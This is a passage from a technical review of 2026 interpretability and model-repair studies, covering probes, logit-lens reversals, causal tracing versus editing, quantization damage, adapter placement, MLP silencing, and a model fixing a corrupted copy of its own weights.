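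Fine-tuning therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, not only how it reads one. This was also true when the question came after the statement, so that the model processed the statement without information about the task. Misreading better describes the problem in Apertus, where most of the change was at the positions that take up information from the statement.

### Human or AI?

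Post-training had the opposite effect on the other main task in *Represented but misread*, which was to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes had a median AUC of 0.83 on short chat messages, 0.97 on newspaper articles and nearly 1 on textbook summaries. The models' answers mostly had AUCs near or below 0.5. Post-training lowered these in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average drop equivalent to going from 0.5 to about 0.4. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain values below 0.5, because it would shift the preference for all texts equally.

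The models probably did not represent authorship as such. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUC of 0.89 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe's, and a probe trained on the newspaper articles ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. The hidden states contain many features of style, and a probe learns from its labels which of them indicate AI authorship in one kind of text. The models had no such labels, and when Laubrock added 16 labeled examples to the prompt, their answers improved reliably in 12 of 17 cases.

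In Apertus and OLMo 2, stitching together layers from the base and fine-tuned models traced the decline on the textbook summaries to the early layers. At layer 16, swapping the two models' hidden states at the words of the text changed nothing, while swapping them at the question transferred the whole difference. Some stitched models did worse than both of the models they came from, so stitching shows which weights are enough to produce the change, but not where the model computes it.

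The training data may explain why the two tasks had opposite results. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but Laubrock's search found no requests to judge whether a text was written by AI. To test the effect of adding authorship examples, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts labeled "human" or "AI". The table gives the AUC of the model's answers.

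| Test texts | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| More news texts of the same kind | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Chat messages | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Correct labels helped wherever the signs of AI writing resembled those in the news texts, but hurt on the chat messages, where those signs are reversed. A news probe fitted to the original base model predicted the trained model's answers to individual chat messages with a rank correlation of 0.68. The labels seem to have connected the answer to features that the model already represented. This is the study's strongest evidence for information that is present but unused.

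### When the "not" is too weak

A model may also register a negation without adjusting its answer enough. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had correctly answered the same question without "not", it repeated that answer, here "Madrid", in 37 to 71 percent of cases. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

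The Gemma assistants that judged negated statements almost perfectly in Laubrock's study did poorly here. The 4B model changed its answer in only 39 percent of cases and the 12B model in 47 percent. The questions differ between the studies, but a model that judges negated statements well can evidently still get negated questions wrong.

Yoon and colleagues traced the negation through Gemma 3 12B in cases where the model did change its answer. Information from the "not" first reaches the words "the capital of" at around layers 8 to 11 of 48. By layers 22 to 25 it has reached the last position of the prompt, where it shifts the hidden state in much the same direction for every question. Subtracting this shared direction restored the original answer in up to 49 percent of cases.

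The shift doesn't yet specify a new answer. Later attention heads retrieve "Madrid" less strongly, while others add support for cities in general, and some MLP neurons promote particular candidates such as "Paris". The model fails if the suppression is too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer, or if its top alternative is the original answer. On this account, the "not" is still represented in failed runs but has too little effect. Yoon and colleagues designed a training objective that requires a larger shift away from more confident answers. It reduced the failures and harmed other abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

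### Wrong in the middle layers, right at the end

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found that middle layers can favor a wrong answer even when the final answer is right. The main test uses 278 pairs of contexts, $a$ and $b$, that differ only in a word such as "not" and therefore call for opposite answers. At each layer $l$, the logit lens gives the lead of one answer over the other:

$$m_x(l) = \mathrm{logit}_l(t_1)-\mathrm{logit}_l(t_2), \qquad \mathrm{DiD}(l)=m_a(l)-m_b(l)$$

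Suppose the contexts are "The door is locked" and "The door is not locked", and the answers are "closed" and "open". If "closed" leads "open" by 3 in the first context and trails it by 2 in the second, the difference is 5. If a middle layer gives "closed" a lead of 1 in the first context and 2 in the second, the difference is −1, so "not" has wrongly pushed the prediction toward "closed". Deng calls the largest such reversal between 25 and 90 percent of the model's depth the "wrong-dip".

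The information can't have been lost in these cases, because the models answered at least 97 percent of the pairs correctly, and late layers can only use information that some position still holds. The state at one position may favor the wrong answer until attention brings in more information from other positions.

The logit lens exaggerates the effect in some models. Deng checked this by inserting middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, where they made the model produce the wrong word. By this measure, the dip in Llama 3 8B was 0.02, compared with 0.72 by the logit lens.

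If late layers correct the answer, damaging them should mainly harm the items with large dips. When Deng removed an eighth of the layers near the end, the items that failed had an average dip of 1.22 in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.43 for the others. In Llama 3 8B, the averages were 1.94 and 0.62. Compressing late layers with low-rank matrices had a similar effect. The dip didn't predict which items failed after quantization to 3 bits, which adds errors at every depth. A small lead for the right answer in the intact model predicted those failures better.

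The theory of late correction doesn't explain everything, because deleting half of the MLP channels in middle layers also mainly harmed items with large dips. Some comparisons also rest on few failures. When Deng silenced the last 15 percent of layers in Qwen2.5 7B, the model failed on 11 percent of the items in the third with the largest dips, or about ten items.

Deng then fine-tuned with a penalty that applies whenever a layer between 30 and 85 percent of the depth favors the wrong answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, with the dip measured in the neutral prompt.

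| Training | Wrong-dip | Accuracy | Accuracy after compressing middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.230 | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.378 | 100% | 87.2% |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 0.068 | 99.6% | 94.3% |

The penalty added 7 points after compression, a significant gain in two of three training runs. But ordinary fine-tuning added nearly 18 points even though it deepened the dip, so the dip can't be the main reason the untrained model was fragile. At 3 bits, the penalty made no clear difference.

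### Late confidence without the right answer

In other errors, the model may never have represented the right answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on more than 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers given with at least 95 percent confidence were 10 to 35 times as common in the post-trained versions.

In Mistral 7B, the logit lens showed almost no lead for these wrong answers until about 85 percent of the way through the layers, when the lead grew sharply. The right answer ranked far down the vocabulary, as it did in the 2-bit models. Many of these errors concern little-known subjects, so the model may never have learned the facts. If a newly trained probe also failed to find the right answer, that would be stronger evidence of its absence than the logit lens result.

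### Late drops and "logic cliffs"

Miyashita (2026) reports in *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2* that category knowledge becomes harder to read in the final layers. Miyashita trains a small network to turn hidden states into lists of zeros and ones, where overlap between two lists indicates a relation such as "an eagle is a bird". The network learns from 42 relations and is tested on 15 new ones.

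Miyashita calls a drop of more than 10 points between the best layer and the last "late-layer collapse" and reports it in 7 of 10 combinations of model and prompt, but the paper's table shows such a drop in only four. The test has 15 items, so each is worth 6.7 points, and three of the four drops amount to two items each. The largest drop, from 87 to 60 percent, was in mpnet, a sentence encoder. Nine of the 15 relations are true, so answering "yes" every time would also score 60 percent.

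A "logic cliff" is a drop of more than 25 percentage points from one layer to the next, which means at least four items. The most prominent cliffs occurred early, at layer 6 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 5 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Both models scored highest later, Gemma with 93 percent at layer 14 and Qwen with 87 percent at layer 11, so the relations were not permanently lost. Later layers could have recovered them from other positions or from the weights, which store facts such as "an eagle is a bird".

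The drops in the final layers may also reflect a change in how meaning is represented, because these layers prepare to predict the next token. Miyashita suggests the drops could contribute to hallucinations, but didn't test whether the models' own answers became less consistent.

### Similar states, different predictions

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the hidden states of words such as "bank" in two contexts. The cosine distance between the two states was largest in the middle layers and then shrank, while the next-word predictions read from them kept moving apart:

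| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Scott and colleagues write that the states are closest together where the predictions differ most, but in GPT-2 and Qwen the states are farther apart in late layers than in early ones. Swapping late-layer states between the two contexts made about 95 percent of the top ten predicted words match those of the other context, which shows that the late states still carry the difference. Such a close match would be expected if the swap was at the position that makes the prediction, since few layers remain to change the result.

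The link to word sense is weaker, because in many of the sentences the clue to the sense comes after the ambiguous word. In "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the words up to "pen" are the same, so a decoder-only model's states at "pen" are identical at every layer. In pairs like "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the states at "bank" differ because of the words before it, which don't include "river" or "money". Putting the clue first, as in "The river bank was muddy", would avoid this problem.

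The results still show that cosine distance is a poor measure of lost information. In Qwen2.5 32B, the distance fell by a third between the middle and late layers even though the predictions became more different.

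## Does the layer where damage shows tell us where to repair it?

Locating damage in a model would be most useful if it also identified the best layer to repair. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They found almost no connection between where a fact seemed to be stored and which layer was best to edit. Later studies of misspelled input and low-precision weights also found that common ways of locating damage are poor guides to repair, although some of their stronger claims go beyond their data.

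### Locating a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the starting vectors of "Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then restored the clean MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

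The study edited 652 facts at nine different layers using ROME, a rank-one method that rewrites one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new answer. If tracing were a good guide, edits at a layer should work best for the facts with a large tracing effect there. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

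ROME edits scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for methods and goals with more room for variation, such as erasing a fact by fine-tuning one layer. It never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variance. It explained the most when the model was trained to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that resembles tracing itself.

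Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing finds the states that carry a fact, but editing requires knowing where a change to the weights most affects the answer. Inferring a behaviour's location from a successful edit is also risky. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where edits at one location seemed to confirm that a behaviour was located there when it wasn't.

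Even for a single fact, tracing can give different layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so they chose layers by testing edits directly. However, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that in models that process speech, layers with larger tracing effects also gave better edits.

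### Three maps of the same errors

Labiosa and colleagues asked a similar question about noisy text. They damaged GSM8K math problems in six ways: typing errors, scanning errors, misplaced spaces, swapped upper and lower case, speech-like substitutions, and homophones such as "their" for "there". In five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, they mapped where the damaged states diverge from the clean ones, where inserting clean states restores the answer, and where a small trained correction helps.

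The divergence followed two patterns. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, it was large in the early layers and had shrunk by between a fifth and three fifths by the last layer, which Labiosa and colleagues call "spike-and-suppress". In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, it started small and grew with depth, which they call "late accumulation". They tested two of the models, Phi-3.5 and Mistral, on other tasks, and each model's divergence followed nearly the same curve across layers for math, exam questions and reasoning puzzles.

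Divergence accumulated more strongly in the late layers of larger models. The table shows the ratio of average divergence in the deepest third of the layers to that in the shallowest third.

| Model | Deepest third relative to shallowest third |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.29 |

The ratio rose with size for all six kinds of noise. However, the two Llama models come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them. A shared offset that changes with depth could also affect the ratios.

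In Phi-3.5 and Llama, the only two of the five models that passed the all-layer patching check, patching in clean states tended to restore more answers at layers where the damaged states had diverged less. The rank correlation across layers between divergence and patching success was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama. Patching restored the most answers at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama.

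These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each model provides only about three to five independent data points. In Llama, divergence rises with depth while patching success falls, and any rising curve correlates negatively with any falling one. The built-in disadvantage of late patches in long answers may explain part of the fall. The correlation for Phi-3.5 is hard to reconcile with its pattern, because it should be positive if both divergence and patching success are highest in the early layers.

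Signs of failure also appeared in later layers than those where patching worked best. Labiosa and colleagues compared divergence on problems the model got wrong with divergence on problems it still solved. In Phi-3.5, the two groups hardly differed up to layer 14 for most kinds of noise. The gap was largest from layer 28 on, at 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. A small early difference can lead to a failure that becomes visible only in much later layers, where restoring the state helps less.

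*MicroLens* (2026) also found that information can be readable in places where changing it has little effect. In questions where the model had to work out that Dallas is in Texas, "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it there redirected the answer in 92 to 98 percent of cases. In later layers, "Texas" was just as readable at the last token, but swapping it there almost never changed the answer.

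### Adapters at different depths

For the third map, Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and kept the rest of the model frozen. Their adapters were of the common LoRA type, which changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. With $r=4$ and $\alpha=8$, the added part responds to only four directions of its input. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the added part has 32,768 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

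The researchers placed adapters in the attention components of four or five neighbouring layers and trained them on damaged problems paired with undamaged solutions. The table shows the change in accuracy on damaged problems, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
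| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Adapters in the middle layers made the models worse, and even the best adapters improved them by about a point at most. When the researchers retrained the deepest adapters in Qwen, the gain of 0.3 became a loss of 0.3. They therefore found layers to avoid, but none where an adapter clearly repairs the damage.

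The other two models were less informative. Gemma's accuracy changed by less than a point wherever the adapters were placed. Mistral lost up to 19.4 points, but it gained 0.1 in a single test with a fifth of the learning rate. Labiosa and colleagues therefore excluded Mistral from their conclusions. The other models' adapters used the same higher rate, so a lower one might have reduced their losses too.

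According to the paper, the layers identified by the diagnostic measures are the worst places for adapters in every model with usable results. The table doesn't support this for patching. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, but adapters at layers 10 to 14 did far more harm than those at layers 0 to 9. In Llama, layers 5 to 9 were the worst in the main experiment, but adapters at layers 10 to 14 lost 12.2 points in a later run. Qwen had no reliable patching map. The researchers chose its layers 8 to 11 using two other indicators, based on weights and gradients, which predicted that these layers would be the best places for adapters, but they were the worst.

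Divergence was sometimes a useful guide to where to place adapters. In Llama and Qwen, it was largest in the deepest layers, where adapters also did the least harm.

### Does an early change disturb every later layer?

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the losses to "cascade disruption". An adapter at layers 5 to 9 changes the input to every later layer, even on clean problems that the model already solved. When they ran clean problems through the adapted models, the hidden states were identical to the original model's before the adapter and different at every layer after it. The total difference was largest for the earliest adapters, and accuracy tended to be lower when the total was larger. The rank correlations ranged from −0.43 to −0.66 in four models, but with six adapter positions per model, none was statistically significant.

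In Phi-3.5, the harm also grew with the number of adapted layers. The model lost 2.8 points with adapters in three middle layers, 5.3 with five and 7.8 with seven.

In all three models in the table, adapters at some later positions did more harm than those at layers 0 to 4, which should not happen if disruption of later layers were the whole explanation. The total difference is larger for early adapters partly because it adds up more layers.

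The adapters may have made the models worse at math in general. Adapters in all layers lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 points in Phi-3.5, 14.1 in Qwen and 11.4 in Llama, about as much as on damaged ones. Training on the example solutions may have replaced the models' usual way of solving problems with a less reliable one. In that case, the deepest adapters might look best only because they change the model least. Training the same adapters on clean problems would test this. If accuracy fell by as much, the noise would explain little of the drop.

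On multiple-choice questions, where answers are short, most effects were close to zero. The largest was a loss of 1.8 points, at layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that small disturbances add up over a long written solution. A worse way of solving problems would also hurt long solutions more than short answers.

### A gain that came from cut-off answers

In an earlier version of the evaluation, repair had seemed to work. That version cut off every answer after 100 tokens, often before the model had stated its result, and marked unfinished answers as wrong. One adapter at layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, but when the researchers allowed 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Its training included a penalty for moving the averaged hidden states away from the original model's. An adapter in Qwen, trained without this penalty,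 went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5.

The short limit had favoured adapters that made the model write less, even when its answers were less accurate. In new tests with the longer limit, the penalty itself lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.9 points. Labiosa and colleagues recommend that any study of a repair on long answers include a control with the same answer length.

### What a failed patch can mean

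The patching checks are also relevant to *Fragile Reasoning*, which classed models' failures as localized, distributed or entangled partly by how often a patch restored the answer. Its patches almost never restored the answer in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Even when Labiosa and colleagues patched every layer at once, they restored only 67 percent of the answers in Qwen and at most 65 percent in Mistral, where the results varied greatly between setups.

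Such a low ceiling suggests a fault in the procedure and is little evidence of how the damage spreads. *Fragile Reasoning* doesn't report a ceiling, so its low figures for Mistral and Qwen could mean either that the damage is distributed or that the patches didn't work.

A ceiling of 65 or 67 percent doesn't by itself explain recoveries near zero, and the two studies used different versions of Mistral and changed the input in different ways. But in Qwen2.5 14B, which passed the check, clean states at layer 23 restored 82 percent of answers, about four times as many as random noise did. This is a reason to doubt that Qwen's failures resist patching.

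*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) also found no single layer in Llama 2 13B or Mistral 7B where patching reliably restored the right answer. The paper cautions that the processing may be distributed, or the method may have missed a local effect. Errors in patching can also inflate the measured recovery. In StableLM 2, a numbering mismatch inserted nearly finished states at every layer, which pushed measured recovery above its supposed maximum.

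### Which layers deserve more bits?

Quantization allows a more direct test, because the original weights are available and researchers can put them back at higher precision. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, rounded nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits. They then raised one layer at a time to 8 bits, which was nearly as accurate as the original, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned on 22 tasks. None of three cheaper indicators reliably found the layers worth restoring:

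- **Changes in attention heads:** tasks whose pattern of head activity changed more also lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38. This fell to 0.05 after accounting for the model and the kind of task.
- **Activation patching:** this pointed to the first and last layers. Protecting both recovered at most 13 percent of the loss in six of the nine models, though it recovered 55.5 percent in Mistral 7B.
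- **Weight statistics:** the spread of a layer's weights identified the best layer in the three Llama models but not in other families. The size of the rounding error was no better.

In most models, the damage was spread widely. Hu and Ramachandran had to restore about half the layers on average to recover 75 percent of the lost accuracy, even when they restored them in order of measured benefit. The exception was Qwen3 8B, where restoring three of the 36 layers (2, 4 and 6) recovered essentially all the lost accuracy. These layers had some of the smallest rounding errors, and restoring them removed only about 7 percent of the model's total weight error.

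Hu and Ramachandran then compared two ways to use a small number of extra bits. The simplest rounding uses one spacing between allowed values for a whole row of a weight matrix, so a single extreme weight widens the spacing for thousands of others. Giving each group of 128 weights its own spacing adds 0.146 bits per weight. Raising a layer from 4 to 8 bits adds 4 bits per weight in that layer, so the same number of extra bits is enough for only $0.146/4$, or 3.65 percent, of the layers, which is 1.3 layers in Qwen3 8B.

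The table shows the percentage of lost accuracy that each method recovered in five of the eight models that allowed the comparison.

| Model | Finer spacing everywhere | Best layers at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6 | 54.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66.9 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 33.4 | 4.8 |

Finer spacing scored 21 to 52 points higher than local repair in all eight models, although the comparison favoured local repair. The researchers had chosen the layers using the same test questions they used for scoring.

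The advantage depends on how many extra bits are allowed, at least in Qwen3 8B. Restoring its two best layers took 0.22 extra bits per weight and recovered 88 percent of the loss, more than finer spacing did with 0.146 bits. Hu and Ramachandran didn't test still finer spacing at 0.22 bits. They also located the damage only under the simplest rounding method and restored only whole layers. So their results don't rule out protecting individual weights, which helped in some of the 4-bit models that Zhou and colleagues repaired.

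### Restoring a state and learning a correction

A patch inserts the exact state from a clean run. A practical repair has to approximate that state without access to the clean text, and it also acts on inputs that need no repair.

Steering with a fixed vector $v$ is the simplest case. Suppose noise changes a clean state $h$ to $h+d$, where $d$ depends on the prompt and its errors. If a share $p$ of all inputs is damaged, the average squared error after steering is

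$$E(v)=p\,\mathbb{E}\|d+v\|^2+(1-p)\|v\|^2$$

This is smallest at $v=-p\,\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the average damage. If one input in ten is damaged, the best vector removes only a tenth of the average damage, because a stronger correction would harm the clean inputs too much. If different errors push the state in opposite directions, $\bar d$ is zero and no fixed vector helps.

An adapter can do better because its effect depends on the input. But it has to detect damaged words, leave clean ones unchanged and infer the intended word. At an early layer, the state at "captial" may contain too little of the surrounding sentence for this. By a later layer, attention has brought in more context, but other positions may already have taken up the wrong information. A patch avoids this trade-off because it supplies the right state directly. It therefore works well in early layers, before the damage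 spreads, even though a learned correction has the least context there.

Raising a layer's precision is closer to patching, since it nearly restores the original weights and needs no learning. In the pairs of layers that Hu and Ramachandran checked, raising the precision of both gave a benefit close to the sum of the benefits from raising each alone. But they still had to try the repair at each layer to find out where it helped.

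### Training can move the target

Learned repairs pose a further problem because training changes which parts of the model matter most for a task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, identified the 800 weight matrices in Mistral 7B that mattered most for a task and trained only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 matrices chosen at random. Training had changed which matrices mattered most, especially in attention.

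Choosing the matrices that were important *after* an ordinary training run gave clearly better results, which suggests that the original choice failed partly because it was out of date. This method is impractical because it requires doing the training first.

Locating the right parts helped somewhat more for removing biological knowledge, which depends mostly on MLPs. The models then got 73.6 percent of the biology questions wrong, compared with 71.6 percent for random matrices, and kept slightly more of their accuracy on other questions. For continuing repeated patterns, which depends mostly on attention, the corresponding figures were 95.5 and 95.2 percent.

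Such methods are hard to judge when the right location is unknown. *LACUNA* (2026) solves this by choosing the weights that will store a piece of information before the model learns it. Researchers can then check a method against the known location, not just against another method.

When there are few possible repairs, researchers can also try them all. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) did this for an image classifier with seven groups of layers, retraining three groups at a time. An earlier version of the paper had presented gradients on misclassified images as a way to choose which layers to repair. The three groups chosen this way ranked 11th among the 35 possible sets. Retraining them removed a net 7 of 453 errors, while the best set removed 18 and the worst added 20. The gradients were better for identifying layers to leave alone, since the most harmful sets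 consisted mostly of groups with small gradients.

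## Can retraining or editing part of a model repair the failure?

A small change to the weights can repair some failures, especially those with a single cause. In experiments from 2026, researchers recovered most of a set of lost answers by disabling one MLP, and a language model found and repaired a corrupted matrix in a copy of itself. Weight edits barely helped with failures that arose in training. More training did help with those failures, but it can also make a model lose answers it could give before.

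### Silencing one MLP

A model may give the right option the highest probability when researchers score a list of options, yet write a wrong answer when it responds directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, found this pattern in 27 of 284 combinations of model and task. In six cases they silenced a single MLP, so that it added nothing to the residual stream, and counted how many wrong answers became right. For comparison, they silenced the attention component of the same layer. They also silenced the MLP on questions the model already answered correctly.

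| Model and test | Layer | Repaired, MLP silenced | Repaired, attention silenced | Right answers broken, MLP silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, LogiQA | 39 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B, LogiQA | 29 | 85.9% | 23.6% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B QAT, LogiQA | 29 | 83.1% | 4.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, PIQA | 10 | 87.5% | 17.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 20 | 67.6% | 33.8% | 1.3% |
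| Llama 3.1 8B pruned, PIQA | 20 | 92.0% | 36.0% | 0.0% |

(QAT marks a version trained to tolerate low-precision weights. Pruning sets a model's smallest weights to zero.)

Silencing adds no information, so the rest of the network must already have favoured the right answer in most of these cases. PIQA questions have only two options, so any switch away from a wrong answer counts as a repair. But silencing the MLP rarely changed answers that were already right, which rules out indiscriminate switching.

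In Gemma 4 12B, silencing the MLP repairs 85.9 percent of these failures but breaks 12 percent of the right answers. The broken answers matter more than these percentages suggest, because a model usually has many more right answers than failures of this kind. If the model gives more than about seven right answers for every such failure, silencing the MLP permanently would lower its score, unless it also corrected other mistakes.

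The paper's main text doesn't mention using one set of questions to choose the layer and another to test it. If the same questions were used for both, the figures would be somewhat inflated, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a layer that repairs 90 percent of 120 answers.

The damage can be concentrated in one layer or spread across several. When Li and colleagues created the failure by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, silencing the MLP of layer 20 repaired 96.6 percent of the answers, and the effect peaked sharply at that layer. In a pruned Qwen2.5 7B, the effect covered a broader range of layers, including 12 and 16.

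They also pushed the computation along a single direction in both failed and healthy runs. In Gemma 4 12B, pushing one way fixed 95 percent of the failures, and pushing the other way made 97.5 percent of the healthy answers fail. In Qwen2.5 3B, the figures were 70 and 10 percent, so a change that repairs a failure doesn't always reveal what caused it.

### Retraining about one percent of the rows

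Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, treat every row of an MLP's three weight matrices as something they can switch off. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect problems that the model gets wrong, and have another model correct each solution with as few changes as possible. Also collect problems that the model gets right.
2. Freeze the weights and learn which rows to switch off to make the corrected solutions more probable.
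3. Let the model write four solutions to each problem with those rows off, score them, and adjust the choice of rows to favour the better solutions.
4. Switch groups of rows back on wherever this hardly affects accuracy.
5. Retrain only the rows that stayed off, using the corrected solutions.

Apart from a term that protects rows on which right solutions depend, step 2 minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{corrected}}+\lambda_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{right}}+\lambda_2\,\bar m$$

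The first two terms are the prediction losses on the corrected solutions and on the solutions the model got right itself, and $\bar m$ is the average share of rows still on. Step 3 is necessary because a model writing its own solution may make an early mistake and never reach the situations in the corrected text.

For a mixed set of GSM8K errors, the method selected 1.49 percent of the rows in Qwen3 8B and 1.40 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives percent accuracy on the public GSM8K test and the average across eight other tests. "First selection" skips steps 3 and 4.

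| Model | Version | GSM8K | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 80 | 66.6 |
| | LoRA | 88 | 66.8 |
| | First selection | 87 | 65.0 |
| | Full method | 91 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 73 | 62.4 |
| | LoRA | 50 | 56.6 |
| | First selection | 73 | 60.0 |
| | Full method | 77 | 61.2 |

Switching the rows off without retraining them had already raised GSM8K accuracy to 84 percent in Qwen and 76 percent in Llama. The advantage over LoRA is uncertain. The individual scores are all whole percentages and the averages match them exactly, which suggests that each test had 100 questions. If so, the full method beat LoRA by three questions in Qwen. In Llama, LoRA was an easy baseline to beat, because it made the model so much worse that its training settings were probably poor.

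Accuracy on the collected errors rose far more, from 0 to 53.5 percent in Qwen and from 6.0 to 75.5 percent in Llama. These figures seem to include the problems used for training, which made up three quarters of the set, and that can be misleading. In a test on medical questions, Llama's accuracy on the collected errors rose from 0 to 81 percent, but its accuracy on the public version of the same exam stayed at 59 percent. The model may have learned those particular answers, or the repair may have caused about as many new errors as it fixed.

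Liu and colleagues report that repaired models keep an average of 99.4 percent of their performance on the eight other tests. That average covers 20 repairs, 14 of which targeted a single, narrow type of error. Llama kept about 96 percent after the medical repair. After five repairs in a row, it kept about 97 percent, but its score on a harder math test fell from 48 to 42 percent.

The narrow repairs provide the best evidence that the choice of rows matters. Each covered 100 variants of one math problem, such as finding an average after dropping the lowest value. Switching off 0.26 to 0.74 percent of the rows raised accuracy to between 76 and 95 percent. For two error types per model, the researchers also ran the same optimization from ten random selections of equal size. Accuracy from these random starts averaged at most 13.5 percent, and the best single one reached 30 percent.

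But the selected rows depended partly on the problems' wording. When the researchers rephrased the problems and switched off the same rows, accuracy rose by an average of 46 points in Llama but only 15 in Qwen. On one type of problem, Qwen's accuracy with those rows off fell from 91 percent with the original wording to 25 percent with the new wording. Switching off rows found by a new search on the rephrased problems raised it to 95 percent.

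### A model repairs a damaged copy of itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B a damaged copy of itself to repair. They had overwritten eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random values 200 times as large as normal. The copy solved none of 200 held-out math problems, while the undamaged model solved 58.5 percent.

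The undamaged model carried out the repair and was told only that some values in the copy were corrupted. It could use Python code to read and change the copy's weights, and it could run the copy up to 20 times. The tools blocked all gradient-based training and gave no access to the original weights.

The model first looked at the copy's hidden states, which grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last, and concluded that the fault was in the earliest layers. The growth was weak evidence, since hidden states tend to grow with depth in healthy models too. The model's first edit raised the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 31 to 69 percent, and another edit also failed.

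It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median one. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and at most 162 in the other matrices it checked. Its first attempt to limit the large weights there was too aggressive and made the copy worse. The next one replaced each weight $w$ with

$$w'=\mathrm{sign}(w)\,\min(|w|,\ 15\,m)$$

where $m$ is the median size of the weights in that matrix. The model applied this rule to the matrix in layer 30, but also to 19 matrices in layers 0 to 10, where it still suspected damage. In a test, 16 answers became right and none became wrong, so it submitted the edit.

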